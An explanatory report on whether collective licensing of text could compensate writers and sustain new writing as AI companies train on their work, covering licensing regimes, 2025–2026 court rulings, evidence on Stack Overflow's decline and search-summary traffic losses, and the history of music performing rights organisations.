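# Could collective licensing sustain human writing in an era of AI training?

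## How collective licensing works and what it would have to achieve

In collective licensing, one body grants permission to use many rightsholders' works at once and shares out the money among them. A rightsholder is whoever owns the copyright in a work, which may be the writer or a publisher. The first such bodies licensed music in the nineteenth century, and the idea spread to printed text in the 1970s, when schools wanted a lawful way to photocopy chapters and articles. In *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025) trace the first photocopying agreement to Sweden in 1973. Both work for the international federation of the societies that license text and images, and they want to extend collective licensing to artificial intelligence.

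Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train AI models on large amounts of human writing, and the models then produce text that competes with some of it. If writers lose income as a result, fewer of them may be able to keep writing. AI companies could pay into a fund that a common body shares among writers and publishers. This might replace some of the lost income, but it is harder to say whether it would also keep people producing new writing.

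### Why one-by-one permission fails

Most of the copyright business runs on individual contracts. A publisher signs a novelist; a studio takes an option on the book. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, call these "high-value, limited-use" situations, in which the deal is worth the trouble of negotiating it. (The Copyright Clearance Center, an American body that sells collective licences, published their paper, so their enthusiasm for the product needs some discounting. The economics at this point are standard.)

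Individual licensing becomes impractical when a user wants a little value from each of very many works. Suppose an article is worth 50 cents to a company assembling training data, but finding its owner, agreeing terms and sending the money costs $40. Both sides would accept a price of 50 cents, but the $40 expense prevents the trade. For ten million such articles, the company would spend $400 million to get $5 million worth of text. According to Gervais and Finlay, the user then usually either gives up or goes ahead without permission and without paying anyone.

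A collecting society replaces those millions of negotiations with a few by issuing licences, collecting fees and distributing the money on behalf of many rightsholders. It first needs a mandate, the authority to act, which comes from the rightsholders or from the law. It then sets or negotiates a tariff, often for a blanket licence, which covers every work in its repertoire for one fee. After collecting the fees, it matches the money to works and links each work to an owner. For the matching, it uses records of what people copied or played where records exist, and samples or rough proxies where they don't. It deducts its overhead, the share it spends on running the scheme, and some societies also set aside a part for cultural and social purposes. The society divides the rest, the royalty pool, using a formula called the distribution rule, and pays it out.

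Each step in distributing license fees reduces the amount that reaches writers. In an example with invented figures, AI companies pay $100 million in a year, overhead takes 15 percent, publishers receive half of the remainder, and 500,000 writers share the other half equally, so each writer gets $85.

Matthew Sag, an American law professor, doubts that collective licensing can be extended to AI. Sag (2026) argues in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that people who point to ASCAP, a large American music society, overlook the difference between paying a few million people and paying hundreds of millions or billions. A society removes the need for individual negotiation, but it still has to find and pay each recipient, which for a forum comment would cost more than the comment is worth. This seems right about the open web. The argument is weaker for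 books, newspapers and journals, whose owners are easier to find and often already belong to a society. But an AI company with a licence limited to those works would still need another legal basis for everything else it copied.

### From choice to compulsion

Societies operate under quite different legal regimes, and the regime decides how much say a writer keeps.

| Form | How it arises | Who may refuse | Who sets the price |
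|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Rightsholders give a society a mandate | Any rightsholder, by staying out | Society and user negotiate; sometimes the rightsholder prices each work |
| Extended collective licence | The law extends a society's licence to rightsholders who never joined | Usually any rightsholder, by opting out | Society and user negotiate; outsiders get the same terms |
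| Mandatory collective management | The law allows rightsholders to exercise a right only through a society | The society, but no individual rightsholder | Society and user negotiate |
| Statutory licence | The law gives permission in return for payment | No rightsholder and no society | A public body sets or approves the rate |
| Levy | The law puts a charge on a product or on revenue | No rightsholder and no society | The law, or a public body acting under it |

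A voluntary scheme's weak point is coverage, because it can license only its members' works. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that small and independent creators often lack the knowledge or time to join. An AI developer that buys the licence could therefore still face claims from any rightsholder outside the scheme. Nordic legislators were the first to close this gap, with the extended collective licence, which also covers non-members' works. The collecting society must already represent a substantial number of the rightsholders concerned, and it must pay non-members on the same terms as members. Non-members can usually opt out, but this protects only those who hear about the scheme in time.

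Under mandatory collective management, a collecting society decides whether to license a work, and the individual writer has no say. In France, for example, writers cannot claim photocopying money themselves. CFC, a society approved by the culture ministry, acts by law for all French and foreign works. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, such a society can still refuse a user, and it can use that threat in bargaining. A statutory licence removes the threat. Swiss schools, libraries and businesses copy under this kind of licence. The society ProLitteris negotiates tariffs with users' associations, and a federal commission has to ratify them, but ProLitteris cannot withhold permission if the talks go badly. Levies go further by removing the link between payment and use. The price of a phone includes a charge whether or not the buyer ever copies anything.

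The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, limits compulsory licensing. Any exception to the author's control over copying must pass a "three-step test": it must apply to certain special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's interests. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, a statutory licence for AI training narrow enough to pass would probably leave developers exposed to other claims, while one broad enough to protect them would probably fail the test. The compulsory schemes under discussion in India and the European Union face this problem.

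### Stock and flow

Even if one of these schemes worked perfectly and paid every writer whose book went into a training set, those payments would not produce any new books. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the stock of text that already exists from the flow of new text that people produce in each period. The usual economic case for copyright is about the flow. Writing takes time and money and its rewards are uncertain, so exclusive rights offer enough of a return to make the attempt worthwhile. A payment in 2026 cannot affect the decision to write a novel published in 2015.

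Paying for old books can still lead to new ones in two ways. The money can fund the next book directly, by giving a writer a few months to work on it or by helping a small publisher keep commissioning. It can also change what writers expect to earn, so that someone deciding whether to start a new project takes future licence income into account.

The two routes need different schemes. Funding works only if the money goes to people who would otherwise stop writing or write less. An author's heirs may have a good claim to a share, but paying them is unlikely to produce new writing. Expectations change only if the scheme will pay for future works, on terms writers can foresee and in amounts that are significant compared with an advance or a salary. A single payment for past copying guarantees neither result, though it might persuade writers that copiers will have to pay in future too. Writers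 may deserve payment for the use of old work whether or not it leads to new work, but a scheme could be completely fair in that sense without helping to sustain new writing.

Training draws largely on the stock of existing writing. Retrieval, in which an AI system fetches current documents to answer a question, relies much more on the flow of new work, such as this morning's reporting. A charge on retrieval would therefore reward new journalism almost automatically but do little for novelists.

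### The law on training in late 2026

An AI company needs permission only for acts that copyright law would otherwise forbid. The law in the United States and Europe is still unsettled on which acts those are.

In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns) unless the rightsholder has opted out. The EU's AI Act confirms that this exception covers training. The opt-out should give a European licence its value, because companies have to negotiate for works whose owners have opted out, but opting out brings in no money by itself. It also works badly in practice, because there is no standard machine-readable format, many crawlers appear to ignore the signals websites send, and courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have reached different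 conclusions about what counts as a valid opt-out.

The EU's highest court now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google in Budapest over the Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred the legal questions to the EU court. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose a solution before the judges deliberate, delivered the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges to set the training questions aside as hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He still answered them, concluding that the exception permits training as a general rule, but warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional.

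Szpunar was less accommodating about retrieval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two considerations: whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by circumventing a paywall, and whether its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the bare facts in a news story. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. A right to refuse also does little for a publisher that cannot afford to use it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion's reasoning assumes publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found.

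American law relies instead on fair use, under which a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Two federal judges in California applied it to books in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its downloading of pirated copies was not, and the piracy finding led to a $1.5 billion settlement. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but Cooper and colleagues report that he did so only because the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments". He thought training on protected works would generally be illegal. Neither judge laid down a general rule, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses.

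The first appeal court to consider AI training found against the developer. In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up, had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on headnotes, the short editorial summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' rival service, Westlaw. The judges called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). They also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling therefore increases the legal risk for companies that build direct substitutes, but it may or may not apply to chatbots.

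A bigger decision is pending in New York, where OpenAI, Microsoft and the writers and publishers suing them have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. Outsiders have filed 56 briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*), and the US government is among those backing fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Wikimedia Foundation took a middle position close to Szpunar's, arguing that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. If courts adopt that position, AI companies will owe money mainly for fresh journalism, and little or nothing for the books that trained their models.

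The most a company would pay for a voluntary licence is roughly A + s × p × D, where A is the value of anything in the deal besides legal protection, such as clean files and prompt delivery, s is the share of the legal exposure that the licence removes, p is the probability that a court finds unlicensed use unlawful, and D is the resulting damages and legal costs. If the law permits training without a licence, p is zero and only A remains. Sag interprets the existing agreements with major rightsholders this way, as markets for access to valuable content. If the society represents few of the relevant works, s is small, and the licence is worth little even to a company worried about being sued. The formula doesn't apply to a statutory licence or a levy, because the legislature orders the payment regardless of how a court would have ruled on fair use.

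Licences also affect the law. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported that the trial judge in the Ross case counted harm to a merely *potential* market for AI training data against the start-up. On that reasoning, a functioning licence market makes unlicensed training harder to defend, which gives collecting societies a motive to offer licences before they have many buyers. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris rely on this argument. Sag rejects it, arguing that owners have no inherent right to charge for transformative uses and that a court cannot create a market by wishing for one.

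### Five questions for any scheme

Collecting societies, levies and statutory payments have operated for decades in other fields, so they have a record to examine. The same five questions apply to each scheme, old or new.

1. **What forced the payer to pay?** It may have been a statute, a lawsuit or the threat of one. Where nothing did, the price should fall towards the value of access alone.
2. **How much did the scheme collect?** A large total can still be small beside what writers earn, or beside what they have lost.
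3. **How much reached the people who write?** Overhead and publishers' shares come out first, and some money never finds its owner.
4. **How did the scheme spread the money among them?** The same royalty pool can become a great many trivial payments or a few substantial ones, depending on the distribution rule.
5. **What does anyone know of its effect on new work?** Answering this takes a comparison with what writers would have produced without the money, and no society's payment records contain that.

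## What AI does to the supply of new writing, and how much new writing AI needs

Collective licensing can help sustain human writing only if AI reduces the amount people write and money brings some of that writing back. The evidence that AI reduces writing is strong for programming questions posted online but much weaker for books and reporting, which are what most licensing schemes cover. There is even less evidence on how writers respond to pay. AI companies' need for new text also matters because it determines how much they would pay for a licence if no court or legislature forced them to.

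### The collapse of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and other programmers answer them for free. Its users have built up roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land, a trade news site, and AI developers relied heavily on that archive to teach early models to program. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives the number of new questions in selected months:

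| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Stack Overflow lost almost half its monthly questions before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain the whole decline. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates AI's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less capable. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25 percent relative to those sites, so a general loss of interest in forums is unlikely to explain the drop. The later collapse is harder to study this way because programmers almost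 everywhere now have some AI tool.

The monthly counts leave out deleted questions, and older months have had longer to lose them, so the true fall is probably steeper. The counts also don't measure reading, and a site can lose nearly all its new contributions while keeping a large readership for its archive. Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community made a similar defence in October 2026, arguing that people have changed how they reach the knowledge but that it is still there, as reported in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). That is fair for existing knowledge, but an archive from 2019 won't help anyone fix a bug in software released last month.

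Advanced questions declined more slowly than basic ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after it, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. Basic questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where models had the most text to learn from. These percentages are shares of a shrinking total, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that complex and uncommon knowledge persists. If Python is typical of the site, users posted about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025.

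The people who answer questions have also become less active. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) grouped users by what they did in the year before ChatGPT's release and followed them for a year after it. Habitual answerers, about 2 percent of users, wrote fewer answers. People who had mostly asked questions began to answer more, but their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Some of the remaining text credited to people was therefore probably written by a model. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which the users with the highest reputations were disproportionately likely to leave.

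It is hard to see how licence money would have prevented any of this. Nobody paid people to post on Stack Overflow. Someone with a bug wrote a question because they needed an answer, and a model now supplies one faster. The experts wrote for practice and reputation, and they can't answer questions that nobody asks. Stack Overflow did sign a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, and the monthly count kept falling. (OpenAI's partner was the company, rather than the people who wrote the answers, so the deal doesn't test what paying them would do.)

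Programmers still ask some of the questions they once would have posted on Stack Overflow, but they ask a chatbot, so the company that runs it has the conversation and the public doesn't. Other experts also can't correct the answers or vote on them, and those corrections and votes were a large part of what made Stack Overflow's text worth training on.

Han and colleagues note that Reddit, where people mostly come to talk to each other, has not seen a decline comparable to Stack Overflow's. Kim and colleagues review earlier research which found that Wikipedia lost more readers and edits on articles whose content ChatGPT could reproduce, while newcomers to Reddit posted more in its factual communities, possibly with AI's help. Restaurant and product reviews are probably closer to Reddit, because a model can't supply the experience that a reviewer reports. Stack Overflow is therefore a poor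 guide to what will happen to online writing as a whole. It was unusually exposed because its questions were short and factual and usually had an answer that the asker could check.

### Search summaries and the news

Professional reporting depends on money from readers and advertisers, and AI can cut that income by keeping readers away. The best evidence concerns Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear in search results. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group saw Google as usual. For the second, the extension removed every Overview before the page appeared and moved the other results up to hide the gap. It sent the third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

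On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, 38 percent fewer than the 0.61 for people whose extension had hidden it. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a later account from Agarwal's business school, puts the drop at 39.8 percent. Searches that ended without a click rose by a third. People who saw Overviews did not search more, and those who clicked through stayed no longer on the publisher's page. Both groups were equally satisfied with their searches. The AI Mode group clicked even less, but so many of its members dropped out or got around the extension that the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

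Users were randomly assigned to see the Overviews or not, so the evidence that Overviews reduced clicks is about as strong as such evidence gets. The finding covers American desktop users and websites of all kinds, of which newspapers are a small part. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that a publisher that loses a visitor can also lose advertising revenue, subscriptions, data about readers and a chance to build a longer relationship. They did not measure whether any publisher then commissioned fewer articles.

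*Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?*, a 2025 working paper by Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues, seems to contradict them. It starts from the idea that a summary makes a click less likely but may show a site to more people, and tests this by comparing weekly traffic across places where Google introduced its AI features at different times. Peukert (2025) reports the early results in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament. After Overviews arrived in the United States, total traffic to news sites there held steady compared with the European Union, which did not have them yet. When ChatGPT began to put links in its answers, news sites gained visits, though each visitor looked at fewer pages.

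Both findings could be right. Overviews appeared on 42 percent of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If people would otherwise click equally often on every kind of search, Overviews cut total ordinary clicks by about 16 percent. A newspaper that gets a third of its visits from search would then lose about 5 percent of its traffic. That loss is easy to miss in noisy weekly data, but it would still matter to a business with thin margins.

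Peukert is more hopeful and points to Google News, which lists headlines with links. When it shut down in Spain, visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8 to 14 percent, so the service must have been sending readers to publishers. The analogy seems weak because an AI Overview often gives people the answer they were looking for, which leaves them less reason to click than a headline does.

More recent traffic figures look worse, but they are weaker evidence of AI's effect. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) cites estimates that visits had fallen in a year by about 30 percent at CNN and about 40 percent at Business Insider and HuffPost. These are raw declines at three sites, with no comparison group. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, also find that newspapers' traffic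 fell after Google launched Overviews in May 2024, but Google also changed how it ranked search results that August.

Zhao and Berman come closest to measuring what publishers produce. They found that newspapers' ads for editorial jobs did not drop suddenly between ChatGPT's release and May 2024, and that these jobs made up a growing share of all the jobs advertised. Publishers did not put out more text, but they added interactive features and pictures, which are harder for a chatbot to replace. These findings are mildly reassuring about the first 18 months, but they predate Overviews, and a newsroom that loses readers in 2025 may not cut jobs until 2026 or later.

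They also found that about three-quarters of the largest publishers told AI companies' crawlers to stay out, and that these publishers' total traffic fell by 7 percent within six weeks, relative to publishers that had not blocked the crawlers. Data on human visitors alone also show a decline, but the estimate is less precise. If a publisher loses readers by refusing access, its threat to refuse is weak in a licensing negotiation. A collecting society that could refuse on behalf of most publishers at once might have a stronger threat, because AI companies could no longer get the same story from a competitor.

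### Freelancers and photographers

Demand for writing and translation on freelance platforms has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, and so have employment and earnings. Peukert cites three studies that found this, and another that found a 24 percent rise in demand for AI-related coding. This is direct evidence that AI takes paid work from people who write. But much of that work is probably commercial copy for a single client, who often ends up owning the copyright. A collecting society would then send the royalty to the client.

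No comparable evidence exists for books. Surveys of authors' earnings can't show on their own whether AI is displacing authors, because median income can also fall when other entertainment takes readers' time or when self-publishing brings in many people who sell very little. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare authors whom AI affects with similar authors whom it doesn't.

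Researchers have made that kind of comparison for photographs. Lin, Goldberg and Lam, Huang and colleagues, and Peukert's own team each studied websites to which photographers upload pictures for other people to use. Peukert summarises all four:

| Study | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lin | A site used its contributors' material for AI training | Output fell 21 percent, while a comparison site stayed stable |
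| Peukert and colleagues | The site Unsplash released images for commercial AI use | Uploads fell about 20 percent, and new images were less novel and varied |
| Goldberg and Lam | A site began to accept AI-generated images | Images made without AI fell about 20 percent |
| Huang and colleagues | One site introduced generative AI and a competitor banned it | Contributions fell at the first site and rose at the second |

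The photographers in the three studies were reacting to different things, so the similar percentages are not repeated measurements of one effect. Those in Goldberg and Lam's study faced new competitors, while those in Lin's study and on Unsplash saw a site turn their pictures into training data. Peukert writes in his executive summary that creators reduce output once they learn that AI trains on their work, but he admits in the main text that none of the studies can show why people stopped.

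The reason photographers quit affects what licensing would need to offer them. One who quit because AI images took her sales needs that income replaced, but one who quit out of resentment might settle for a small payment, or might only want to be asked first. There is some evidence of resentment at Unsplash, because the site mostly gives pictures away and its contributors had little direct income to lose. But some may have counted on the exposure to bring in commissions.

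A fall in uploads to one site also doesn't prove that people create less. Suppose two sites each receive 100 photos a week, and then photographers start uploading 10 of the first site's photos to the second instead. The first site now receives 18 percent fewer photos than the second, although photographers are taking as many as before. Huang and colleagues' results look a little like this. The explanation is less likely for Lin's results, because the comparison site stayed stable, but the missing photos could have gone to a third site.

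All of this concerns images. A photographer can upload a photo in minutes and stop overnight, whereas a book takes a year or more, often under a contract the author has already signed. Writers might therefore react more slowly, or by never starting the next project, which is harder to observe. The stock-photo studies are a good reason to suspect that AI discourages writers, but not to assume that the 20 percent figure applies to books.

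### Whether pay raises written output

Introducing copyright where there was none can have a large effect on creative work. When Napoleon's conquests brought French copyright law to parts of Italy, composers there produced more and better operas. Lengthening existing copyright has done far less. According to the research Peukert reviews, when Britain extended copyright in 1814 and the United States did so in 1998, prices rose with little or no increase in new work.

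The reason is that the extra income comes so late. The American law extended copyright from 50 years after the author's death to 70. If an author publishes a book 30 years before dying, and it earns $1,000 in each of the added years, that $20,000 arrives between 80 and 100 years after publication. At a discount rate of 5 percent, it is worth about $250 on the day the book comes out, and most books no longer earn anything 80 years after publication.

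Writers might well respond to money due next year, even though longer copyright terms didn't lead them to write more. Peukert cites research by the economist Ruth Towse, who found that artists spend more time on their art when they expect it to earn more. This seems plausible for writers too, since many support themselves with another job and could work fewer hours at it. The failure of longer terms is a better argument against paying authors' heirs out of money meant for new work.

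The amount matters as much as the timing. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, the $85 payment in the earlier invented example buys less than three hours of writing. A few thousand dollars could pay for a month or two, which might decide whether a part-time novelist finishes a draft. The same sum would make little difference to a bestselling author who was going to write the next book anyway, but royalty statements don't show which writers are close to giving up.

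People also write for reasons other than money, such as self-expression, status and the pleasure of taking part, and payment can weaken those motives. The evidence comes mostly from volunteering, civic duty and blood donation, so the concern applies more to Wikipedia's volunteer editors and people who post on forums than to novelists, who have always taken advances. For most unpaid text, then, a royalty would probably be too small to attract anyone, and a larger one might attract the wrong people. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, warns that paying by volume could encourage contributors to submit masses of AI-generated material.

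Staff journalists differ again, because they earn a salary and their publisher decides how many of them to employ. Licence money can pay for more reporting only if the publisher spends it on reporters, and it could equally go to debt or dividends. Authors face a similar problem when their publishers take a share of the money before paying them. Towse concluded in 2006 that, apart from a few top stars, artists earned relatively little from the copyright system, even though collecting societies had considerable revenues.

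Peukert admits that there is little evidence on how much additional work a given payment would produce. Most studies report average incomes in the creative industries, but it would be more useful to know how people respond when their pay changes. Collecting societies hold records that could help, and he proposes that regulators give researchers anonymised access to them. Until someone does that research, any claim about how many books a given fund would produce is a guess.

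### How quickly text goes stale for AI

An AI company that has already copied most of the public web gains less and less from each additional page of the same kind. It needs new writing mainly to keep its models up to date, and how much it needs varies a lot between kinds of text.

News goes stale fastest. A model whose training data ends in June can't report the result of an election in November. In a field experiment on automated news recommendations, Peukert and colleagues found that personalisation stopped working after a day and a half without fresh data. The data were readers' clicks rather than articles, so the experiment only suggests how quickly the text itself loses value.

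Reference text goes out of date at different rates. An explanation of long division lasts for centuries, while a software manual can be wrong after the next update. Han and colleagues report that the share of Stack Overflow questions about OpenAI's programming interface rose almost nineteenfold after ChatGPT's release, though only to 0.15 percent. Somebody has to write about a new tool before a model can learn about it from text, and that may be the company that made the tool.

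Peukert counts literature and scientific research among the slow-moving fields. A model can learn how dialogue works from novels of any decade, but it can't learn about new books from old ones. Research that Peukert cites found that models answer questions about a copyrighted book better if the book was in their training data. That gives developers some reason to want one copy of each new novel, but no reason to care whether publishers bring out 10,000 novels a year or 8,000.

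### Substitutes for new human text

Developers can also have a model write training text for the next one. The standard objection is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. A model reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones. If a second model is trained only on the first one's output, its training data contains fewer rare cases and its own output contains fewer still. After several rounds, the text becomes narrow and unreliable. In late 2025, Cooper and colleagues relied on this research to argue that synthetic data can't replace human writing, and so did Peukert.

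They probably overstate the danger, which is greatest when synthetic text replaces human text. A developer that keeps its human archive and adds to it should avoid the worst. Peukert's argument that models can only recombine what they have already seen is also hard to accept for programming and mathematics, where a developer can let a model attempt a problem many times, check the results by computer and train on the successful attempts. The claim holds fully for news, because a model cannot work out what a town council decided last night unless somebody went to the meeting or the council published a record.

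*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues from a theoretical model that as AI improves, people rely on it more and their writing grows more alike, so later models learn less even from new human text. If this is right, developers have a particular interest in unusual writing, which markets tend to underpay for.

A second substitute is to commission text. A company that lacks good examples of medical reasoning can hire doctors to write exactly the examples it wants. Small, specialised collections can be very effective. In a 2024 test of 310 models given extra training on such collections, most outperformed GPT-4, a much larger general model, on a wide range of tasks. Commissioning pays people for new writing, but the company deals with each expert directly, so it doesn't need a collecting society. It also usually keeps the text to itself, so the public gets nothing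 new to read.

Retrieval gives companies a continuing reason to deal with publishers. Cooper and colleagues report that bots fetching pages in real time are overwhelming websites. Publishers have responded with paywalls and exclusive contracts, so the supply of openly available text can shrink even if journalists write as much as ever. Peukert counts at least $300 million in deals that AI developers had signed with news publishers, scientific publishers and book authors by September 2025. That total doesn't separate training from retrieval, and companies rarely disclose how often they retrain or how much their products depend on recent material. The economics suggest that demand has moved from training to retrieval, but these gaps make that conclusion premature.

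Even if courts decide that training is legal, a news publisher can still sell access to its future reporting, while most novelists would have to rely on a legislature to make AI companies pay.

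## Performing rights organisations in music

American songwriters gained a legal right over public performances of their work in 1897, but it earned them almost nothing for nearly twenty years. Restaurants, hotels and dance halls across the country played their songs every night, and no composer could keep track of them all. In 1914 a group of songwriters and publishers founded ASCAP, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, to sell those venues a blanket licence. ASCAP is a performing rights organisation, the music trade's term for a collecting society that handles public performances, including broadcasts and streams as well as concerts. Britain's equivalent, now PRS for Music, started in the same year.

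### How venues, broadcasters and streaming services came to pay

Restaurants paid for music only after losing in court. The composer Victor Herbert, one of ASCAP's founders, sued Shanley's, a New York restaurant whose singers had performed one of his songs. Shanley's argued that it charged only for the food. In 1917 the Supreme Court ruled for Herbert, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "If music did not pay, it would be given up." Radio stations made a similar argument, since their listeners paid nothing. A federal court in New Jersey rejected it in 1923, in a case against a department store that ran a station to promote itself.

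At Columbia Law School's *Kernochan Symposium 2024* (2024), Anu Sawkar, a lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission, described ASCAP's dispute with radio stations over fees. In 1932 ASCAP set its fee for stations at 5 percent of their advertising revenue. The stations resented the rising cost, and in 1939 they founded a competing society, BMI (Broadcast Music, Inc.), which attracted country and blues writers who couldn't join ASCAP. When ASCAP demanded 15 percent, the stations stopped playing its members' music and played BMI's songs and out-of-copyright tunes instead. ASCAP settled in 1941 for less than it had demanded.

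By then nobody doubted that stations needed permission to play ASCAP's music, but ASCAP still couldn't charge whatever it wanted, because the stations had other music to play. An AI company can similarly refuse an expensive licence if it can make do with commissioned, synthetic or out-of-copyright text.

The Justice Department sued ASCAP and BMI in 1941, alleging price fixing. One song gives its owner little market power because a station can play another, but a blanket licence puts a single price on thousands of songs that would otherwise compete. The government wanted to keep the convenience of the licence, so it settled with each society through a consent decree, a contract that a court enforces. Under the decrees, the societies may license only performance rights, and their members stay free to deal directly with users. The societies must license anyone who asks and charge similar users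 the same rate. If a society and a user can't agree on a fee, a federal judge sets it.

Songwriters can choose whether to join ASCAP, but ASCAP cannot refuse to license a user. For ASCAP, the arrangement is therefore close to a statutory licence.

Music publishers tried to loosen the decrees in 2014. They wanted to withdraw their streaming rights from ASCAP and BMI and bargain for higher rates themselves, while leaving bars and shops under the blanket licence. The Justice Department refused, and a second review that ended in 2021 also left the decrees unchanged. Sawkar, who worked on the first review, argues that the societies' market power is still a concern. A streaming service needs nearly every song, so it has to deal with all the societies and couldn't repeat the radio stations' boycott.

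Streaming services also need the mechanical right to copy a song, which American law provides through a statutory licence. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, sets the rate. Spotify, Apple, Amazon, Pandora and Google have filed their proposals for 2028 to 2032, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026). Songwriters' income from a stream therefore depends partly on negotiations that can end up in court and partly on the board's rate.

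### From a station's revenue to a songwriter's statement

A British commercial radio station pays PRS a share of its net broadcast revenue, which is roughly its advertising income. For the year to September 2026, PRS for Music's *Commercial radio licence* sets the rate at 3 percent for stations with revenue of up to about £1.08 million, with bands of 4 and 5.25 percent above that. A station that earns £1 million owes £30,000. If music fills less than 15 percent of its airtime, the rate drops to 1 percent and the station owes £10,000.

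The same three percentages already applied in 2006, as a copy of the tariff that Music Choice (2006) filed in an American royalty case shows. A tariff like this spares everyone the job of pricing individual songs, and the fee grows with the station's business. (The station also needs a licence from PPL, a separate society that represents recordings rather than songs.)

PRS then has to work out which songs earned the money. Stations report what they play, but a society can't know how many people heard each song, so PRS estimates this by weighting each minute of music by the time of day, using audience surveys. It then divides the station's money by the total number of weighted minutes. In an example adapted from PRS's own, £10,000 from a station is left after administration costs. The station plays 400 minutes of music in the quietest hours, 300 in the middle band, which count double, and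 200 at peak time, which count triple. That makes 400 + 2 × 300 + 3 × 200 = 1,600 weighted minutes, worth £6.25 each.

| Time of play | Weight | Royalty for a three-minute song |
|---|---|---|
| 7 pm to 6 am | 1 | £18.75 |
| 6 am to 7 am, and noon to 7 pm | 2 | £37.50 |
| 7 am to noon | 3 | £56.25 |

The BBC pays PRS for Music one fee for all its stations, and PRS must first divide that fee among them. In 2013 PRS published two of the resulting rates. A minute of music earned £4.08 on the BBC Asian Network and £0.52 on Radio Cymru, the BBC's Welsh-language station. PRS based half the allocation on how many people listened and the other half on how many could have listened.

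A three-minute song played on the Asian Network earned £12.24. The publisher usually gets half and the writers share the rest, so two co-writers would each have received £3.06, compared with 39 pence each for the same song on Radio Cymru. Welsh-language musicians disliked their rates enough to leave PRS and set up their own society, Eos, to bargain with the BBC.

Performing rights organisations generally pay songwriters their half of the royalties directly. A publisher can't withhold that half to recover an advance, so songwriters receive some money even before the advance is recovered. A text licensing scheme that pays all royalties through publishers doesn't give writers this protection.

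The deduction for administration depends on where the money comes from. PRS for Music kept 8 percent of the streaming royalties it collected across several countries in 2025, according to its *Annual Report & Financial Statements*. For songs played in public on a radio or television, its *Administration rates* lists a deduction of 23 percent. The difference makes sense, because a few large companies account for most streaming, while the public performance money comes from hundreds of thousands of shops, restaurants and offices. AI licensing would probably resemble streaming in having few payers, so collecting the money should be cheap, and most of the expense would be in finding the writers.

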